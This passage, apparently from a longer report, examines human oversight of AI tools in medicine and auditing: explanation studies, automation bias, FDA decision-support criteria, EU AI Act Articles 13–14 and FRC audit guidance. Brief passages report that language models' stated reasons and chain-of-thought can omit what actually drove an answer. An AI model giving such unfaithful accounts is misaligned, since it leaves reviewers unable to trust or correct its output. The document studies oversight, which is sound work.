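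Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and matter less once people have learned to trust it. None of their participants had used an AI-driven tool of this kind, so their conclusion is a prediction. If it is right, users may have stopped reading explanations by the time a model develops a new fault.

In some cases in the Danish study, an explanation did correct a person's oversight. One invented patient had low scores on all the questionnaires, and the psychologists found the case hard to assess. The model suggested a specific phobia, and its explanation pointed to the patient's statement that they had one. Some psychologists had missed that answer and could check it in the record at once.

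### Auditors' accounts of their tools

*AI Use in Auditing*, by Seethamraju and Hecimovic, reports 14 interviews, mostly with partners and staff at the four largest audit firms. A senior manager said the firm avoided tools that were "like huge black boxes" because clients would not accept them and they would not meet documentation standards. A technology specialist said auditors would have to explain to regulators how an AI tool reached its conclusions. Both were concerned with defending the work to other people, and neither mentioned catching the tool's mistakes.

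Firms generally left the use of AI tools optional, but managers who chose not to use a mature tool had to explain why. Interviewees believed that narrow tools, training and human review would control automation bias. Seethamraju and Hecimovic concede that this may be optimistic and call for more evidence, including from the companies being audited. Some interviewees described the tools as a way to win and keep clients, which gave them a reason to sound confident.

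One partner was less sure. The partner said that the AI will not get enough experience to work well if firms automate only small routine tasks, but that auditors will lose experience if firms give the AI tasks that require judgement.

*Auditor judgment in the fourth industrial revolution* (Samiolo, Spence and Toh, 2024) is the largest interview study, a peer-reviewed paper based on 44 interviews with auditors, regulators and suppliers of AI software. According to Seethamraju and Hecimovic, it found that junior auditors learn by thinking through low-value tasks and would lose that chance if firms automated those tasks. It also found that auditors need experience of such tasks to use AI well on more valuable ones. This fits the loss of skill that technology dominance theory predicts, although interviews cannot measure how much skill anyone has lost.

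*Navigating Professional Skepticism in the Age of AI* collected interviews and written answers from seven junior auditors in Sweden. Where firms actively encouraged questioning, the auditors felt confident about challenging an AI tool's output. Where guidance ended after induction, confidence depended on the individual. Seven people are far too few to show how common either situation is, and auditors who feel able to challenge an output may still fail to notice a wrong one. But the result suggests that a junior auditor may understand the tool's reasons, suspect a fault and still say nothing, a problem that a better explanation would not solve.

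### A vendor's survey

In a widely quoted survey, 88% of auditors said AI risks undermining professional judgement. The survey was paid for by Caseware, which sells audit software with AI features. Caseware's *New Research Shows Two-Thirds of Audit and Accounting Professionals Actively Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC questioned 1,005 directors, partners and other senior decision-makers in six countries. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the junior staff who do much of the checking.

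The figure also depends on which answers count as agreement. Accounting Today's *Auditors worry AI undermines professional judgment, trust* reports that 88% agreed "to at least some degree", while Caseware's *AI is now core to US audit firms* (2026) gives 36% for what appears to be the same question. The 88% probably includes people who agreed only slightly, but Peecher and colleagues cite it without that qualification. It seems that most respondents saw some risk and about a third were clearly worried.

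In the same survey, 64% of respondents said auditors should always validate AI outputs that they base professional conclusions on. The published results don't show how often respondents' own staff validate outputs, or whether they find errors when they do.

### Justifying a decision and catching an error

Clinicians and auditors want explanations both to justify a decision to a patient, client, colleague or inspector and to detect errors when deciding whether to accept the model's output.

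Both clinicians and auditors strongly want to be able to justify their conclusions. Some of the German participants imagined using the SHAP chart to discuss a prognosis with patients or colleagues, and one thought the two-value rule would suit a letter to a family doctor. An intensive-care doctor in Australia said that such tools become "bargaining chips" within a clinical team, because people trust data in black and white more than someone's intuition. Bloomberg Law's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026) reports a survey of audit clients, in which finance executives expected auditors who use AI to explain better how they reach their findings.

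A good justification usually gives short, familiar reasons for the decision. But to catch an error, a person needs to see what counts against the output, such as opposing evidence, missing or outdated data, or a poor record on similar cases. The two-value rule might work well in a letter, but it would give a cardiologist little help in finding a mistake. Ten of the 15 German participants complained that it was too simple or told them nothing new.

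The SHAP chart has a similar weakness. It showed that the prediction depended most on NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain, and ten participants said the chart fitted their own clinical judgement. That agreement makes the prediction easy to defend, but NT-proBNP could also top the chart if the model greatly exaggerated its importance. Nine participants thought the chart told them something about the prediction's accuracy, although SHAP doesn't test whether a model's output is right. The researchers had built the model from only 173 sets of test results and considered it unfit for clinical use, which the chart didn't show.

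The Danish display was better suited to finding errors. It listed the features for and against each suggestion and showed how much the model's estimate varied when the software repeated the calculation with small parts of the network switched off. One psychologist said that if the ranges for two conditions overlapped too much, the team should review the case.

The table of hypothetical changes could also prompt doubts. One cardiologist objected that a sodium level in it would be incompatible with life, and another participant pointed out that nobody can lower NT-proBNP directly. But an unrealistic scenario does not prove that the model is faulty, because software that searches for changes that would alter the prediction may not check whether they are possible in a patient. Six participants also misread the scenarios as a series of measurements over time.

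An inspector can conclude from an audit file that the tool was suitable even though the file contains a wrong output. To catch the error, the auditor needs to know why the tool gave a particular journal entry a high rating and didn't flag similar ones. Sometimes the same explanation can both show that the tool was suitable and help the auditor catch errors, as the reason for the flag does in the FRC's journal-entry example.

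The two purposes can also conflict. A language model can write a fluent rationale, and users who paste it into a patient's notes or an audit file may miss a gap they would have noticed while writing their own reasons. Hospitals and audit firms could reduce this risk by showing users the evidence for and against an output before they decide, and asking them to write the justification afterwards.

Eight of the German participants wanted several kinds of explanation together. One suggested showing the SHAP chart by default and the hypothetical changes on request. This would save time in routine cases, but people would probably ask for more detail only when something already looked wrong. The HIV clinician similarly would skip the explanation after agreeing with the model.

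### Stated views and actual behaviour

People's ratings of an explanation do not reliably predict how it affects them. In the fetal-age experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, participants who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more. But in the sepsis experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors who rated explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely.

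The two experiments measured different things, but their results may also differ partly by chance, because the fetal-age result comes from only ten people. The true correlation between their ratings and the change in their error could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.9. "Useful" can also refer to either purpose. A doctor might value an explanation because it would help defend a dose to a colleague, but that would not make the doctor follow the advice more closely.

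People may also be unable to see how a tool affects their own work. Many doctors in the US veterans' hospitals noticed no change in their detection rate, although detection had risen at the sites with AI. The clinicians surveyed in Kenya all credited their tool with a benefit that the later trial could not confirm for patients.

Auditors may also leave out some of their reasons for distrusting AI without realising it. They may blame a tool's opacity when part of their reaction, as Peecher and colleagues' experiments suggest, comes from feeling that their own skills are losing value. Their profession also requires scepticism, so few are likely to tell an interviewer that they accept a tool's output without checking it.

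Software could test some of these statements in ordinary use. A tool could ask HIV clinicians for their own risk rating before showing the model's, then log whether they opened the explanation and changed their minds. The clinic could then see whether they look for reasons mainly when they disagree with the model. With later test results, it could also see how often both the clinician and the model were wrong in cases where the clinician skipped the explanation.

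## What the rules ask of the human reviewer

The rules for medical and audit software generally depend on a qualified person being able to review a model's output and reject it when it is wrong. The experiments and field studies can test whether people are able to do this. The rules differ in how much they rely on it. In the United States, a clinician's ability to review a recommendation can exempt software from regulation as a medical device, while the UK's audit regulator treats human review as one of four safeguards.

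### When a clinician's review replaces the regulator's

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much diagnostic software. A law passed in December 2016 exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a test or monitor.
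2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives them recommendations.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

Under the first criterion, tools that analyze X-rays or mammograms remain devices no matter how well their results are explained. The exemption matters most for tools that use written records, such as one that suggests diagnoses based on a patient's symptoms and laboratory results.

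To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the inputs the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. For each patient, the software should also show relevant details, including any inputs that are missing, corrupted or unexpected. In one of the agency's examples, a tool lists treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient's details match a practice guideline, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record.

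A tool's test results help a clinician decide how far to rely on it in general, but not which of its recommendations to reject. A warning that a laboratory result is missing is more useful for spotting a bad recommendation, because it can reveal a fault in the case at hand. The clinician can also easily check whether a recommendation matches a published guideline. A language model's diagnosis is much harder to review, because the reasons it gives may not be the real ones.

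The fourth criterion concerns what developers intend the software to make possible, not what clinicians do with it. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests, but it does not generally ask for evidence that clinicians catch wrong recommendations. In the 2025 Lahore trial, trained physicians were free to question ChatGPT's advice but still did much worse when some of it contained errors. Nobody had designed that advice to meet the FDA's criterion, so better information might have reduced the drop in their performance. But the trial shows that physicians can miss errors in advice even when they are free to review it.

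The evidence more strongly supports another FDA distinction, under which software that advises patients or caregivers still counts as a device. In the Nature Medicine study of skin conditions, wrong advice with a convincing explanation lowered lay people's accuracy but not physicians'.

### Urgent decisions and single answers

The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions unable to meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. A tool that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events may fall outside the agency's oversight, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours does not. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a presentation by two FDA officials, lists alarms for stroke and sepsis among the tools that still count as devices. Epic's sepsis alarm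 was of this kind.

The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. It cites one source, a 2004 conference paper on decision support in time-critical systems. The claim is plausible, but having more time does not reliably protect people from the bias. The physicians in Lahore showed it even though they had an average of 12.5 minutes for each written case. And short visits did not make the clinical officers in Kenya defer to their tool.

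The FDA also holds that a list of options can meet the third criterion but a specific diagnosis or instruction cannot. It relaxed this rule in January 2026 and does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, describes the new guidance as allowing more products onto the market without the agency's prior review.

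There is little evidence that lists protect clinicians from wrong advice. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when it came as a list than as a single diagnosis. Relaxing the rule may therefore do less harm than it seems. A harder problem is that software may give a single wrong diagnosis and wrongly treat all others as implausible, leaving the clinician with no list to prompt a second thought.

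### The power to override in the EU

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed, and deployers, who use them at work. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. These systems must also come with concise, complete, correct and clear instructions (RGPD, *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*).

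Article 14 covers human oversight. Under the current text, in European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
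- stop it safely.

These abilities cover several of the six conditions for a right correction, such as understanding the output and having the authority to reject it. But Article 14 does not require an explanation to be faithful, and no law can ensure that a person who overrides a model is right to do so.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias is also a limited safeguard, since training in how to judge a language model's output did not fully protect the Lahore physicians. A warning about a particular output, such as the traffic lights in the second Lahore trial, shows a reviewer where to look, and a general reminder does not.

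Reviewers need the power to override, but participants in almost all of the experiments had it and still followed wrong advice. Its value depends on how well people choose when to use it. A stop button is more useful against a systematic error, if someone has noticed the error.

For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It doesn't require this for diagnosis, where the same plausible output could mislead two reviewers. Good care also doesn't always need a second reviewer. In the Swedish screening trial, AI sent many mammograms to one radiologist instead of two, and screening found more cancers.

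### Which tools the EU rules cover, and when

Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to any system. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities.

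National Law Review notes that medical devices belong to the later group. A diagnostic model is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The duties may change before 2028. The amendment lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection. A European Commission (2025) proposal on medical devices would also change the list of product laws in Annex I.

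Ordinary audit tools are not high-risk, because Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, but not the audit of company accounts. A tool that rates journal entries or estimates a bank's loan losses therefore falls outside Articles 13 and 14. It could become high-risk if an audit firm also intended it for a listed purpose, such as evaluating employees.

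Audit firms in the EU still have a general duty to support their staff's knowledge of AI. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, but the amended Act requires them only to take measures to help staff develop it. Most of the detailed expectations for audit tools come from auditing standards and regulators such as the FRC.

### What "appropriately explainable" means

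In its June 2025 guidance, the FRC expects firms to record how they made each AI tool "appropriately explainable". The standard depends on the tool's purpose and its place in the audit. For neural networks, the FRC accepts approximate or post hoc explanations of how inputs influence outputs.

Rudin objects that explanations that only approximate a model must be wrong somewhere. This matters little in the FRC's journal-entry example, because the auditor goes on to check the entry itself. An equally approximate explanation is riskier for a loan-loss estimate, because the auditor has no correct figure to check the estimate against.

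Firms can keep much of the documentation for a tool in a central record. The record covers how the firm developed and tested the tool, when auditors should use it, and what training they receive, including ways to reduce automation bias. The audit file should show how the team used the tool's output to reach a conclusion or plan further work. If auditors check everything a research tool produces against its cited sources, the FRC accepts that they may need to document less about the tool.

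These records would help an inspector judge whether the firm chose a suitable tool and used it properly. They would be less useful for measuring how much auditors rely on the tool, because the FRC does not ask auditors to record their own view before they see its output. The guidance is not prescriptive, and the FRC assesses firms only against the auditing and quality-management standards.

ISA 220, the international standard on managing the quality of an audit, identifies automation bias as a threat to professional scepticism. ISA 500, on audit evidence, requires auditors to consider whether the information they use is relevant and reliable. The body that sets these standards proposed a revision of ISA 500 in 2022 and later combined that work with its standard on responding to risk. In the US, the PCAOB amended its standards in 2024 for audits that use technology to analyse large sets of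 data. Under the amendments, auditors who use set criteria to pick out items for investigation should consider whether those items reveal a misstatement, a weak control or a risk they had missed.

### Three risks and four safeguards

The FRC's March 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI identifies three ways a tool can harm an audit. The tool's output can be deficient, the auditor can misuse a sound output, or the firm's methodology can allow a use that does not meet auditing standards.

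A model without faults can still produce a deficient output. In one example, an auditor asks a tool to assess a company's financial controls one by one and combine the results, but not to look for weaknesses that several controls share. The tool may therefore rate the whole set too highly, and an auditor who checks each individual assessment might find nothing wrong.

The third risk arises because AI can examine every item in a set of records, whereas auditors traditionally test a sample. Examining every item gives wider coverage but may provide weaker evidence about each one. Treating a quick automated reading of 10,000 contracts as equivalent to 10,000 careful tests would overstate the evidence, even if the tool worked as its developers intended.

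The FRC describes four groups of safeguards to reduce the risk of deficient output: system design and development, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. Firms decide how to combine them. A tool may need less review if it performs consistently well in tests, and more if auditors write their own prompts. The FRC accepts a higher risk of deficient output if the new procedure still leaves a lower overall risk of missing a misstatement than the alternatives.

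Two of the FRC's design suggestions need care. It says that one language model can review another's work because models have different abilities and biases, but research has found that more accurate models tend to share errors. It also suggests showing a model's chain of thought, with references to the information considered, so that auditors do not misinterpret the output. The references are useful because an auditor can check them. The chain of thought may help to clarify what the output covers, but tests with planted hints show that it often leaves out what influenced the answer.

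### What the FRC expects of reviewers

Under the 2026 guidance, reviewers need enough expertise to identify a deficient output, so the reviewer sometimes needs to be a specialist. They should check that the output is complete, accurate, internally consistent and consistent with what they know of the company. They should also apply scepticism and be aware of automation bias. For agentic tools, a person may also review intermediate results or authorise the next step. The FRC warns that automation bias can affect these decisions too, so a wrong early approval could affect every later step.

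Review may include forming an independent view to compare with the tool's output. For instance, an auditor reviewing a tool's list of audit risks might also identify possible risks without the tool. The guidance does not say whether to do this before or after reading the tool's list, though a view formed afterwards would be less independent.

Two invented examples in the guidance show how much the reviewer's task can vary. In the first, a tool summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings and cites the passage behind each point. The auditor must still read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate. This is a strong safeguard because only someone who has read the original can spot an omission. But the reading takes up much of the time the tool might have saved, and a tired auditor may skim minutes that already have a fluent summary.

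In the second example, a tool scans a company's contracts and selects those most likely to involve misstated revenue. The auditor tests the selected contracts but does not have to check the tool's classification of each one. Instead, the auditor considers whether the results fit what they know of the company and watches for signs of a systematic fault. The tool also refers a question to the auditor when its confidence in the answer is low.

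The contract example fits the experimental evidence better than a rule that depends on a person catching every error. Most of the firm's confidence comes from testing the tool on varied contracts before release. But if the tool selects only 45 of a company's 50 higher-risk contracts, careful testing of those 45 may reveal nothing about the other 5. The firm can lower the threshold so that the tool selects more contracts, but it still needs to sample the unselected ones or use other procedures to find what the tool missed.

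### Can a duty of oversight make matters worse?

Some critics think requirements for human oversight do harm by making faulty tools seem acceptable. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies legitimise flawed tools without fixing them. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes another critic with a similar worry, that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

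Green's first objection is too strong as a general claim about medicine, because radiologists reading brain scans and Swedish mammograms did better with AI. These results show that people and tools can do well together, but they don't show that people can reliably pick out the tool's errors.

The second objection applies most clearly to the FDA's exemption. The agency does not regulate the exempted software as a device, partly because clinicians have an opportunity to review its advice. If clinicians cannot in practice find the errors, the exemption removes one safeguard by relying on another that does not work. The objection is weaker against the FRC's approach, because firms also have to consider design, testing and training.

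The main argument in defence of oversight duties is that they bring other safeguards with them. A named person who must answer for the result has a reason to ask how the tool performed in tests. Documentation lets an inspector or another team trace a fault across many cases, and testing can reveal errors that no single user would see often enough to recognise. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch half of the errors, leaving 5%. If better design and testing cut the error rate to 2%, and reviewers grew less alert and caught only a quarter of the errors, 1.5% would remain. (This ignores right answers that reviewers spoil.)

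That defence depends on tests that resemble real use. A model with a fault such as the asthma rule can pass every test if the test data contain the same misleading pattern. Clinicians and auditors can also be wrongly blamed for errors they had no realistic chance of noticing.

The two sides partly agree, because Green also wants organisations to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that people can oversee it as planned. None of the rules described here clearly requires this. The FDA mentions usability tests for some products, Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and the FRC suggests monitoring how a tool affects audit quality. The FRC's earlier review found that none of the six largest UK firms formally monitored this effect. A regulator could provide much of what is missing by asking organisations how many known errors typical users caught in a trial, and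 how many correct outputs they rejected.

### Who can repair or withdraw a tool

The person who reviews an output can usually reject it, but seldom has the power to correct the tool itself.

| Action | In a hospital | In an audit firm |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | The clinician | The auditor |
| Restrict or suspend the tool | A governance committee or clinical lead | The central team that approves tools |
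| Change the model | Usually the manufacturer | The firm if it built the tool, otherwise the supplier |

In the US, the manufacturer of a diagnostic model may need the FDA's permission before making a significant change to it, which guards against careless repairs but can delay good ones. The FDA can order a recall in serious cases. It has no such role for software that meets the exemption, so hospitals and developers have to find and correct its faults themselves.

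Large audit firms build some of their own tools, so they can investigate a fault, change the model and release a new version to every team. The FRC suggests recertifying a tool when someone observes a performance problem or an update materially changes its performance. Firms have less control over the language models inside many newer tools. They usually cannot inspect the training data, and the supplier may update the model, so the FRC advises them to control whether and how updates reach their auditors.

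Hospitals can therefore often tell from patients' outcomes that a model is wrong, but they depend on the manufacturer to fix it. An audit firm may be able to fix its own model within weeks, but it may never find out that the model has a problem.
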